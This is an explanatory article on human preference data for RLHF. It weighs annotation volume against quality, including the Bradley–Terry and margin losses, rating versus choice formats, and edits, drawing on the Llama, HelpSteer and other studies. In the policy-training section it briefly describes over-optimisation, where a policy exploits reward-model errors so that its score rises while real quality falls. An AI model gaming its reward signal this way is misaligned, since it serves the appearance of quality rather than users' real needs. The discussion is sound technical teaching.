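# Volume versus quality in collecting human preference data for RLHF

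## What is human preference data, and what do volume and quality mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the judgement make up a preference comparison, or pair. Developers collect thousands or millions of pairs and use them to make the model more likely to give the kind of response that annotators pick. A budget covers a limited number of annotator hours, so a developer has to choose between many quick judgements and fewer careful ones.

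RLHF comes late in a model's training. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the model to continue a passage. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers written out in full. Demonstrations take a long time to write, and qualities such as tone or tact seldom have a single right answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, the technical report on a family of chat models from Meta, say they stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. In a check of 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those the annotators had written, which gave the team another reason to put more effort into comparisons.

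### One comparison, from prompt to policy

In an invented example, the prompt is "Can I freeze hard-boiled eggs?" Response A is a cheerful yes that advises freezing them whole. Response B explains that the yolks freeze well but the whites turn tough and watery, so it recommends freezing only the yolks. The annotator picks B. B is usually called the chosen response and A the rejected one.

The pair goes to a reward model, which is typically a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number. For a prompt x and a response y it outputs a score r(x, y), and its job is to predict which responses people will prefer, including responses that no annotator has ever seen. To learn this from choices alone it needs an assumption about how choices relate to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden positive strength p and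 sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

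Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all the pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.2, and the annotator chose B. The gap between chosen and rejected is −0.5, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38 and the loss is about 0.97. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise B's score relative to A's. When the gap reaches +0.5, the probability is about 0.62 and the loss about 0.47. The slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(gap), which falls from 0.62 at the first gap to 0.38 at the second, so a pair that the model ranks against the label moves the weights more than a pair it already ranks in line with it. The arithmetic is the same when the label is wrong, so if a hurried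 annotator had picked A, training would have widened A's lead.

The last step is policy training. The policy is the language model that users will eventually talk to. It writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as:

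average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where τ sets how strict the penalty is. Without it the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the egg comparison and others like it happened to teach the reward model that caveats are good, a policy in free pursuit of score might come to hedge everything. The name for this is over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Touvron and colleagues relied for most of their rounds on a simpler procedure, rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. They added PPO on top only in the later stages.

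Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same pairs in a single stage, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by dividing the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. It then uses these scores in the same pairwise loss.

### What volume can count

The obvious measure of volume is the number of comparisons, but that number depends on how the developer forms them. UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose judgements come from AI models, has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Using every possible pair of responses gives six comparisons per prompt, or 384,000 in total. Developers commonly pair only the best-rated response to each prompt with one random lower-rated response, which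 gives 64,000. The larger set of comparisons covers no more topics than the smaller one. Conversations also inflate the count, because an annotator who states a preference at every turn produces several comparisons from one exchange.

The number of distinct prompts and the number of labels per pair are separate quantities. A developer collecting 3,000 judgements can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. A dataset's headline size seldom makes clear which approach the developer took.

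Not all the pairs in a file are usable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, examines Arena Human Preference, a public set of 84,402 pairs. It counts 53,502 valid pairs, about 63 per cent, after dropping those with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses.

### What quality can mean

Quality can mean correct labels, as in the egg question. Egg whites do go rubbery in the freezer, so an annotator who looks it up will choose B. But a label is correct as long as the chosen response is better than the alternative, and Lambert notes that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair in which both responses are wrong. Some prompts may have no correct label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. More careful labelling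 reduces noise but does little about ambiguity, for which the only remedy may be to decide whose preference the model should follow.

A correctly labelled pair can still provide almost no information for training a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison carries about the reward model's parameters is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is σ(gap) × (1 − σ(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores. It falls from 0.25 when the scores are equal to about 0.045 at a gap of 3. The second factor grows with how much the responses differ in the features the reward model uses. Comparing a sensible response with gibberish therefore provides almost no information because the outcome is predictable, as does comparing it with a light paraphrase of itself because the features barely differ. Useful pairs have responses that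 differ in some real respect and a verdict that is hard to predict.

High agreement between annotators is weak evidence, on its own, of a good dataset. Touvron and colleagues found that annotators agree more often when one response is distinctly better than the other. A developer can therefore raise agreement by giving annotators easy pairs, which makes the dataset look cleaner but means each label adds less information.

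The prompts in a preference dataset matter independently of their labels. Ten thousand cooking questions give a reward model little training in judging code. Meta's team asked annotators to choose between two responses and rate how much better the chosen one was, mainly because this let the team collect the widest range of prompts. *Rufus-Air* is a more extreme case, with one training stage that used the prompts from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF set but not the human labels. Instead, an existing open reward model scored the policy's own responses.

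Quality also includes relevance to the model being trained. Comparisons between responses from that model or a closely related one are called on-policy data. As a policy improves, its responses change, and a reward model trained on the old ones has to score text unlike anything in its training set. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can drop quickly, and they gathered new comparisons from the latest version of the chat model before each round of tuning. A comparison can therefore lose quality over time even if its label stays correct. Once the policy has stopped recommending frozen whites, the egg pair is of little further use for training it.

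There is no standard way to divide these topics. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses efficiency and quality separately. It puts the search for informative pairs under efficiency, and both the annotators and the choice of what to show them under quality. The classification matters little, since an uninformative pair takes up an annotator's time just like any other.

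### Why the two compete

According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference data that is both large-scale and high-quality is expensive and time-consuming to collect. With a fixed budget, spending more time on each comparison means collecting fewer of them. Suppose a budget covers 1,000 hours of annotation. At two minutes a pair, enough to read both responses and go with an impression, it yields 30,000 comparisons. At eight minutes, enough to check a factual claim, it yields 7,500. Having a second annotator label every pair halves either number. Specialist annotators cost more per hour, though prices vary a great deal. On-policy data must also be labeled quickly, because even a careful label is less useful if it arrives after the policy has changed.

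The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how many hurried labels are worth one careful label. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension in which each annotator has a reliability β that multiplies the score gap, so the probability of choosing the better response is σ(β × gap). With a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 0.5 does so 62 per cent of the time. When two responses are close in score, the information in a label grows with the square of β. Halving the reliability therefore removes about three quarters of the information, and it takes four hurried labels to replace one careful label. In the invented example above, four hurried labels take exactly as long as one careful label, so the two approaches break even. If the extra six minutes raised accuracy from 62 per cent to only 68, the quick labels would provide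 more information for the same annotator time.

The calculation overstates the benefit of volume because it assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared habit, such as favouring the longer answer when short of time, does not, and a model trained on a larger dataset only learns it more firmly. The single β is also too simple, because the same person may be reliable on recipes and close to guessing on tax law. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed reliability too restrictive for that reason.

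Some improvements avoid the trade-off between volume and quality. A script can remove empty responses without using annotator time, and choosing better pairs can make each label more valuable without slowing anyone down. Volume and quality conflict most over how long annotators spend on each pair and how many labels to collect for it.

### How large the datasets are

The clearest public comparison of dataset sizes is from 2023, when Touvron and colleagues compared Meta's own collection with earlier ones. In the table below, an example consists of a prompt, any earlier conversation, and one response. Text length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

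| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 3.0 | 152.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 3.0 | 251.5 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371.1 |
| Meta, safety and helpfulness together | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 798.5 |

Meta's collection has more than a hundred times as many comparisons as WebGPT (built for a model that answers questions with the help of web pages) and nearly twelve times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness set. Meta's annotators also had to read examples about three times as long as those in Anthropic's helpfulness set, so the gap in work is even wider. The same comparison includes 1,038,480 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which were almost free to obtain. Meta used public datasets to train its first reward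 models and kept that data in the mixture afterwards, having seen no harm from it, but it still commissioned more than a million comparisons of its own.

Comparable figures for today's leading models are mostly unpublished. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows how the newest models balance human and AI judgements. Disclosure has also declined in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 and that training data is among the most opaque subjects. Meta, which was open about Llama 2, released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

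Developers still use human comparisons, though. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the model's training text. Anthropic's system card for the same model mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Neither document gives the number of comparisons, the number of labels per pair or the time an annotator spends on each comparison.

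## Should annotators choose, rate or edit?

The time a comparison takes depends partly on what the annotation form asks for. Once an annotator has read two responses, picking the better one takes a single click. The form can also ask how much better it is, or ask for a score for each response or a corrected version of the better one. Each of these slows the annotator down, so the added detail has to improve the trained model more than the extra comparisons the annotator could have made in that time.

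### The forced choice

The egg example was a forced choice, in which the annotator has to name one of the two responses as better and the file records only that choice. Training uses the pairwise loss, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 wrote each prompt themselves before comparing the responses to it. This probably explains why Touvron and colleagues linked binary comparison to a wide range of prompts. Annotators who judge quickly have time to write another prompt, so a quick format adds new topics as well as new labels. Touvron and colleagues said other schemes were worth considering but left them for future work, so the choice reflected Meta's priorities more than any test against ratings.

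Some pairs of answers have no obvious winner, and forms differ in whether they let the annotator record a tie. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the tie button on Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint because the number of points is even.

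The standard loss has no place for a tie, but a small change makes room for one. If a tie counts as half a vote for each response, the loss becomes

−½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap),

which is lowest when the gap is zero. Training then pulls the two scores together. A tie therefore does carry information, and a developer who throws it away loses some of what the annotator's reading time paid for.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, collected without a tie option. The team wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Annotators could decline to pick a winner only by marking "neither response is valid", an option for pairs so bad that choosing between them would be pointless. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three verdicts closest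 to one another. In 22 per cent of cases the average rounded to zero, in effect a tie, and the team left those pairs out of training. Forcing each person to decide had turned many close calls into contradictory verdicts, which would have gone unnoticed with only one annotator per pair.

Annotators forced to choose between two close responses may also rely more on habit. In the same dataset, they preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses. Helpfulness scores for the individual responses also favour the second, by 39.3 per cent to 33.9, so the choice format may contribute little to the imbalance.

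### Asking how much better

Many developers also ask annotators how strongly they prefer the chosen response. Llama 2's annotators rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with the last level also covering "unsure". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, describes nearly the same four levels for text and a seven-point scale for comparisons about images. Anthropic's eight-point scale ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert, though, Anthropic trained its reward model only on which response annotators preferred.

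Meta did use the strength in training Llama 2's reward models. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the gap:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m),

where m grows with the stated strength. Take the egg question again, at the point where the chosen response leads by 0.5 and the plain loss is about 0.47, with a slope of size 0.38. If the annotator called the chosen response "significantly better" and that level has a margin of 3, the same gap gives σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08, a loss of about 2.58 and a slope of 0.92. Training keeps pulling hard until the gap approaches 3. For a "negligibly better" pair the margin is zero and nothing changes.

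The team tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model and compared them with the loss without a margin. Accuracy below is the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the annotator's preferred response higher.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margins (m) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
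| Large margins (m) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy with small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy with large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margin improves accuracy by at most half a point over all pairs. Large margins improve it by 1.6 points on pairs with a clear winner but slightly lower it on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues think accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model, so they had some reason to accept that tradeoff. They also noticed that the margin pushed scores towards two extremes, and algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed.

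The differences between the levels are far larger than the margin's effect. On Meta's helpfulness test, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 per cent of "better", 60.9 per cent of "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent of "negligibly better", where chance would give 50 per cent. This suggests that annotators have a fair idea which of their own judgments are unreliable. The last figure doesn't show whether the reward model or the labels are at fault, because annotators also agree less with one another when the responses are similar.

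The accuracies also give a rough check on the margins. If the reward model were perfect and annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the four accuracies would correspond to typical reward gaps of about 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The first drop is more than twice as large as either of the others, whereas both of Meta's sets of margins fall in equal steps. These gaps are only indicative because real reward models are imperfect, but there was no particular reason to expect equal steps.

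Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the improvements from it diminished as the data grew. Few developers, if any, have said more directly that volume can replace detail, though the paper gives no figures for this. Meta kept collecting the strength labels because it used them to decide which pairs to train on.

Developers can also use strength labels to track how their data changes. Over Llama 2's 14 weekly batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell, because the chat models were improving and both responses were often good. This shift also makes the margin less useful, since it helps most on pairs with strong preferences.

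### Scoring each response by itself

With a rating form, annotators score each response without comparing it to the other. The thumbs-up button in a chat product is the simplest version. HelpSteer2, the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended, has five-point ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training on ratings is ordinary regression. The loss is the squared difference between the reward model's predicted score and the annotator's, so the Bradley–Terry model isn't needed.

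Training a reward model on ratings gives its scores a fixed meaning. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness rating of 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and a reward model trained on these ratings typically stays within that range. The best Bradley–Terry reward model in the same work produced scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard benchmark, and only the differences between its scores for the same prompt are meaningful. A developer who wants to discard every response below some standard can therefore do so only with the ratings model. Rating four responses to one prompt also orders up to six pairs.

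A comparison can't record that both responses are unacceptable. In Llama 2's safety data, where annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, both responses were unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs, yet annotators still chose a winner in each. When Touvron and colleagues added a term to the loss that used the safety labels, the share of unsafe responses that the reward model caught rose from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent, while its accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent. The labels took little extra work and mainly improved the model's ability to detect unsafe responses, which comparisons alone don't identify.

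Ratings are coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. Among HelpSteer2-Preference pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators showed a consistent preference 45.5 per cent of the time. Deriving preferences by subtracting one rating from the other loses all of these. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pairs derived this way worked comparatively poorly for Bradley–Terry training. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who rank them.

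### Scores and preferences on the same pairs

The two formats are hard to compare fairly because public datasets usually contain only one of them, for different prompts. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on the five scales, then chose one of six preference grades, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and then wrote a justification. After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained, 6,766 of them for training. Wang and colleagues trained all the reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a response known to be better above a worse one.

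The team also introduced another way of using strength. It multiplies the loss by m instead of putting m inside it:

−m log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. A "much better" pair then counts as if it appeared three times in the data. Unlike the margin, this doesn't require the gap to reach any particular size.

| What the reward model trained on | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
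| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, strength ignored | 91.5 |
| Preferences with a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences with the loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best reward models trained on ratings and on preferences scored about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotator recorded. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score by 1.2 points, and including it as a margin in the loss recovered none of that. Combining the formats scored higher than using either alone, which fits the finding that people often prefer one of two responses they rate equally.

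The experiment holds the pairs constant rather than the annotators' hours. On a fixed budget, a developer who collects both ratings and preferences gets fewer pairs than one who collects only one of them, so the extra 0.7 points from combining them may cost more than it appears. The annotators had also just rated both responses on five scales when they stated a preference, which may have made them more careful than they would be with a form that asks only for a preference.

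The advantage of using preference strength also faded when the team trained policies on the preferences with DPO. Policies trained with the plain loss, the loss with a margin and the scaled loss scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts. The uncertainty was about three points either way, so any effect of preference strength on the policy was too small to detect on this benchmark.

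Written justifications did worse. A model trained to write out a comparison of the two responses, as the annotators had, and then name the better one scored 88.1. The same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The justifications were presumably the slowest item on the form, but they contributed nothing as training data. Wang and colleagues warn that they were free-form and few in number, and that more structured guidance could change the result. Justifications may still help a developer find out why annotators disagree.

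### Letting the data set the scale

Both the margin and the scaled loss need someone to choose the numbers. Should a strong preference count twice as much as a weak one, or three times? Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing in these formulas describes how a person arrives at a strength label. They borrow a standard statistical model for ordered categories. The gap between the two scores is a position on a line, and thresholds cut the line into bands, one for each answer on the form. The probability of an answer is

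σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap).

Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. Suppose the learned positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the negative thresholds mirror them, and the gap in favour of B is 1. The model then gives "B is slightly better", the band from 0.5 to 1.5, a probability of σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or about 0.24. "B is better" gets 0.26, "B is much better" gets 0.12, and "About equal" gets 0.20, since the model treats a tie as one of the possible answers. The three verdicts in favour of A share the remaining 0.18. The training objective also penalises large thresholds. Without this penalty, a model that fitted every label could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same ever-larger number.

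Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks. In each of the twelve resulting cases, they compared learned thresholds with three hand-set methods: the margin, the scaled loss, and a method that turns each level into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest. The version with mirrored thresholds had the highest average score in seven cases. It led the best hand-set method by 4.1 points in one RewardBench case and trailed it by 3.9 in another, and its average lead over all twelve was about 0.2 points. The best hand-set method varied from case to case, so a developer who picked one in advance would often have picked wrongly. Learned thresholds are attractive in practice because they remove that choice.

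The difference in the size of the mistakes was larger. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B made 433 errors after plain Bradley–Terry training and 282 with the ordinal method, and the average amount by which it scored the worse response above the better one fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This could matter more than the accuracy, because confident errors are the ones a policy can exploit. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but some of the fall in the average may only reflect it, since the penalty on thresholds tends to keep all scores small and a policy trainer can rescale rewards.

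The labels are hard to predict, even for a model built to predict them. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained reward model gave the exact level at most 16.1 per cent of the time.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume even less about the labels. One annotator's "clearly better" may be another's "slightly better", so their method uses only the order of strengths within a group of comparisons, for example those by one annotator. It sorts the group from strongest to weakest and puts a fixed score of zero at the end. Training then makes that order as probable as possible. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, the first stronger, the probability is

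e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, from the fixed zero. Comparing the gaps with zero trains the model to score the chosen response higher, and comparing s₁ with s₂ trains it to give the stronger preference a wider gap. For a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to e^s / (e^s + 1), which is σ(s), the usual Bradley–Terry probability, so comparisons with no strength label can go into the same training run.

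The method can use any signal of preference strength. The team tried three on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and averaged the RewardBench 2 results over 30 runs.

- The annotator's own statement, "slight" or "clear", improved on plain Bradley–Terry training by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and matched the plain method's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.
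- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the preference is strong, performed poorly.

The preference strength implied by several people's choices was a much better guide than the strength people reported. The comparison is slightly unfair to reported strength, because "slight" and "clear" are only two levels and the method can rank only pairs with different labels. Measuring agreement also requires several labels per pair. If a developer has to buy three more labels for each remaining pair, that costs more than using 30 per cent fewer pairs saves, but a developer who already has several labels per pair gets the benefit at no extra cost.

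Response time may have failed as a signal of preference strength because the annotation form was long. In simulations, the method that used it matched the plain one with only 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and write justifications. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that all this lengthened the recorded times and hid their connection with strength. If they are right, asking for more detail spoiled a signal that would have required no extra work from annotators.

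### Does the second click pay for itself?

Using preference strength improved reward-model accuracy by 0.5 points at Meta, 1.2 in HelpSteer2-Preference with the scaled loss, and a doubtful 0.6 in *ResponseRank*. These tests compare methods on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't account for any extra annotator time. Rating strength probably adds little, because the annotator has already done the slow part, which is reading. In the hypothetical budget of 1,000 hours at two minutes a pair, ten more seconds per pair for a strength rating would reduce the number of comparisons from 30,000 to about 27,700.

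Inconsistency is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on both direction and strength, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, and dropping the 10 per cent of tasks where even those were far apart, raised the score to 0.843. Removing the pairs that averaged to zero raised it to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, since verdicts picked for their similarity are bound to agree. The cleaned labels also needed three to five people per pair, which takes far more than ten seconds of annotators' time.

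It therefore seems reasonable to collect a single click recording how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response, mostly because it adds so little to the cost of annotation. That rating may be more useful for sorting pairs afterwards than in the loss. The case for long forms is much weaker. Extra detail seems to help when it answers a question that the choice leaves open, as the safety label did, but to add little when it only refines the choice.

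### Correcting the response

Edits are the most expensive kind of annotation except for responses written from scratch. In Llama 3's text data, annotators who had chosen a response could then improve it, either by changing the text directly or by telling the model what to fix. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The reward model trained on all three responses, whose ranking contains three preference pairs.

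An edit locates the error and supplies a corrected answer, which a choice can't do. Suppose the better answer about eggs had also said that frozen yolks keep for five years, and the annotator changed this to a few months. The original and edited answers now differ only in that claim, so the reward model can't learn to score the edited one higher based on length or tone, as it could when comparing the original with the cheerful wrong answer. The edited answer is also a better target than anything the model wrote, and a developer can use it as a demonstration. When an annotator chooses between two flawed answers, the chosen one keeps its flaw, and DPO will make that answer more likely.

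The pair's narrowness is also a drawback, because near-identical responses usually carry little information. If the model has no internal representation of how long yolks keep, it will learn little from the edited pair, but it might have learned several things at once from two quite different responses. Edits therefore suit specific, very important errors.

Tool use is such a case. When a model has to search the web or run code before answering, one conversation can contain several messages from the model, and a mistake in an early one ruins the rest. Meta's annotators therefore judged one message at a time, choosing between two candidates or, if both had major problems, editing one of them. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. If annotators had been forced to choose between two bad messages, the conversation would have continued from a mistake, and all their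 later judgments would have been about how well the model recovered from it. To reduce editing, Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use. It also started annotators on single-turn tasks and only later moved them to longer ones.

For questions about images, Meta asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the chosen response, because such tasks have a low tolerance for them. It made the edits optional, since "there is a trade-off between volume and quality in practice". As a hypothetical example, if a choice takes two minutes and an edit takes ten more, annotators can make 30,000 choices in 1,000 hours, or 5,000 if they edit every chosen response. If they edit only one in ten, the average falls to three minutes, and they can make 20,000 choices and 2,000 edits in the same time. Any realistic figures would favour selective editing over editing everything.

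Editing a draft takes less time than writing from scratch. When Meta collected example conversations about images, annotators could start from a model's draft and correct it, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits this with raising both the volume and the quality of the data. People or Meta's best models also rewrote and verified every sample in a small set of image conversations, and a final round of DPO on this set significantly improved human evaluations. Because the set mixes human and machine rewriting, the result is stronger evidence for careful correction in general than for paying people to do it.

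*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, gives the most detailed public account of human edits. The team split the work between two groups of annotators. Three to five people in the first group each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on a response, opening with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most, reasoning that outliers tended to be mistaken and that several readers notice different faults. The second group then rewrote the response to follow the feedback. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part, producing feedback on 81,642 responses but edits of only 14,461.

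The edits needed supervision, because in the early stages many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they personally thought needed changing. These bad edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits of the same responses made them 33 characters longer. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that deleting text is easier than writing it. Training on the bad edits unchecked would have taught the model that shorter is better. The team had such tasks redone and kept both versions, which gave it 3,274 responses with a good and a bad edit that were useful as comparisons.

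A model trained to edit by imitating the human editors often just copied the original response. The team's explanation is that editors leave most of the text unchanged, so copying already predicts most of the words correctly. The team dealt with this by adding comparisons, training the model to prefer good edits over both bad edits and unchanged copies.

With separate models for drafting, feedback and editing, the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard in March 2025, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4 and DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. The drafting model alone had scored 85.0 in HelpSteer2-Preference. This shows that human feedback and edits can train a useful reviser, but not that they beat comparisons per hour of annotator time, because the system also used much more computation on each answer to generate many drafts, comments and revisions.

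An edit is only worth paying for if the annotator can improve on the model's response. That was already in doubt with Llama 2, whose answers often rivalled human-written ones. Wang and colleagues did not send editors any response that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, since nobody could meaningfully improve it, or not helpful, since it needed rewriting from the start. Editing suits the responses in between, and as models improve, more of their responses to ordinary prompts become too good to edit. Editors still found the most to add in coding, where their edits made responses 782 characters longer on average. The team attributes this to added comments, explanations and handling of cases the model had missed.

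## Which models' responses should be compared?

A developer has to generate two responses before an annotator can choose between them, rate them or edit them. The pair should be informative, and both responses should resemble what the model in training writes, but these two requirements are hard to meet together.

### Where the two responses come from

A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, so running it twice on one prompt usually gives two different answers. How different they are depends partly on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the more likely one gets about 0.94 at T = 0.5 and 0.67 at T = 2. A high temperature therefore makes answers more varied,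 but it also causes more mistakes and can't add knowledge. If a model assigns almost no probability to saying that frozen egg whites turn rubbery, no sensible temperature will produce a pair in which one answer mentions it.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues varied the temperature and also took the two responses from different variants of the chat model. Variants of one model share most of their training, so their responses are close to what the next version will write. For the same reason, the two responses are often about equally good.

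Meta paired less similar models for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta deployed several models after each round, some trained on different mixtures of data, and took the two responses to each prompt from two of them. To collect annotations on coding prompts, it also built a coding specialist by branching off the main pre-training run and continuing for a trillion tokens, more than 85 per cent of them code. It used a multilingual specialist to collect annotations in languages other than English until the main pre-training run ended. Specialists can usefully widen the gap between the two responses, because the better one may show a skill that the main model lacks. For questions about images, Meta drew responses from a pool of its best recent models, updated weekly.

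Meta also created some of its image comparisons synthetically. A language model inserted a subtle error, such as a changed object or a calculation mistake, into a good answer, and the altered version became the rejected response. These pairs don't need human labels, but the inserted errors may differ from those the model being trained would make. Meta also reused answers that rejection sampling had discarded, since these were more realistic negatives.

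*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went furthest from the single-model approach. Its 40,476 pairs come from 17 models built by several companies, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, with two different models answering each prompt. Three to five people judged each pair. Mixing strong and weak models evidently doesn't guarantee a wide gap between responses. For general, scientific and coding prompts, the verdicts clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, but for multilingual prompts, which went to the same models, the most common overall verdict was a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the different company supplying those annotators encouraged more cautious verdicts.

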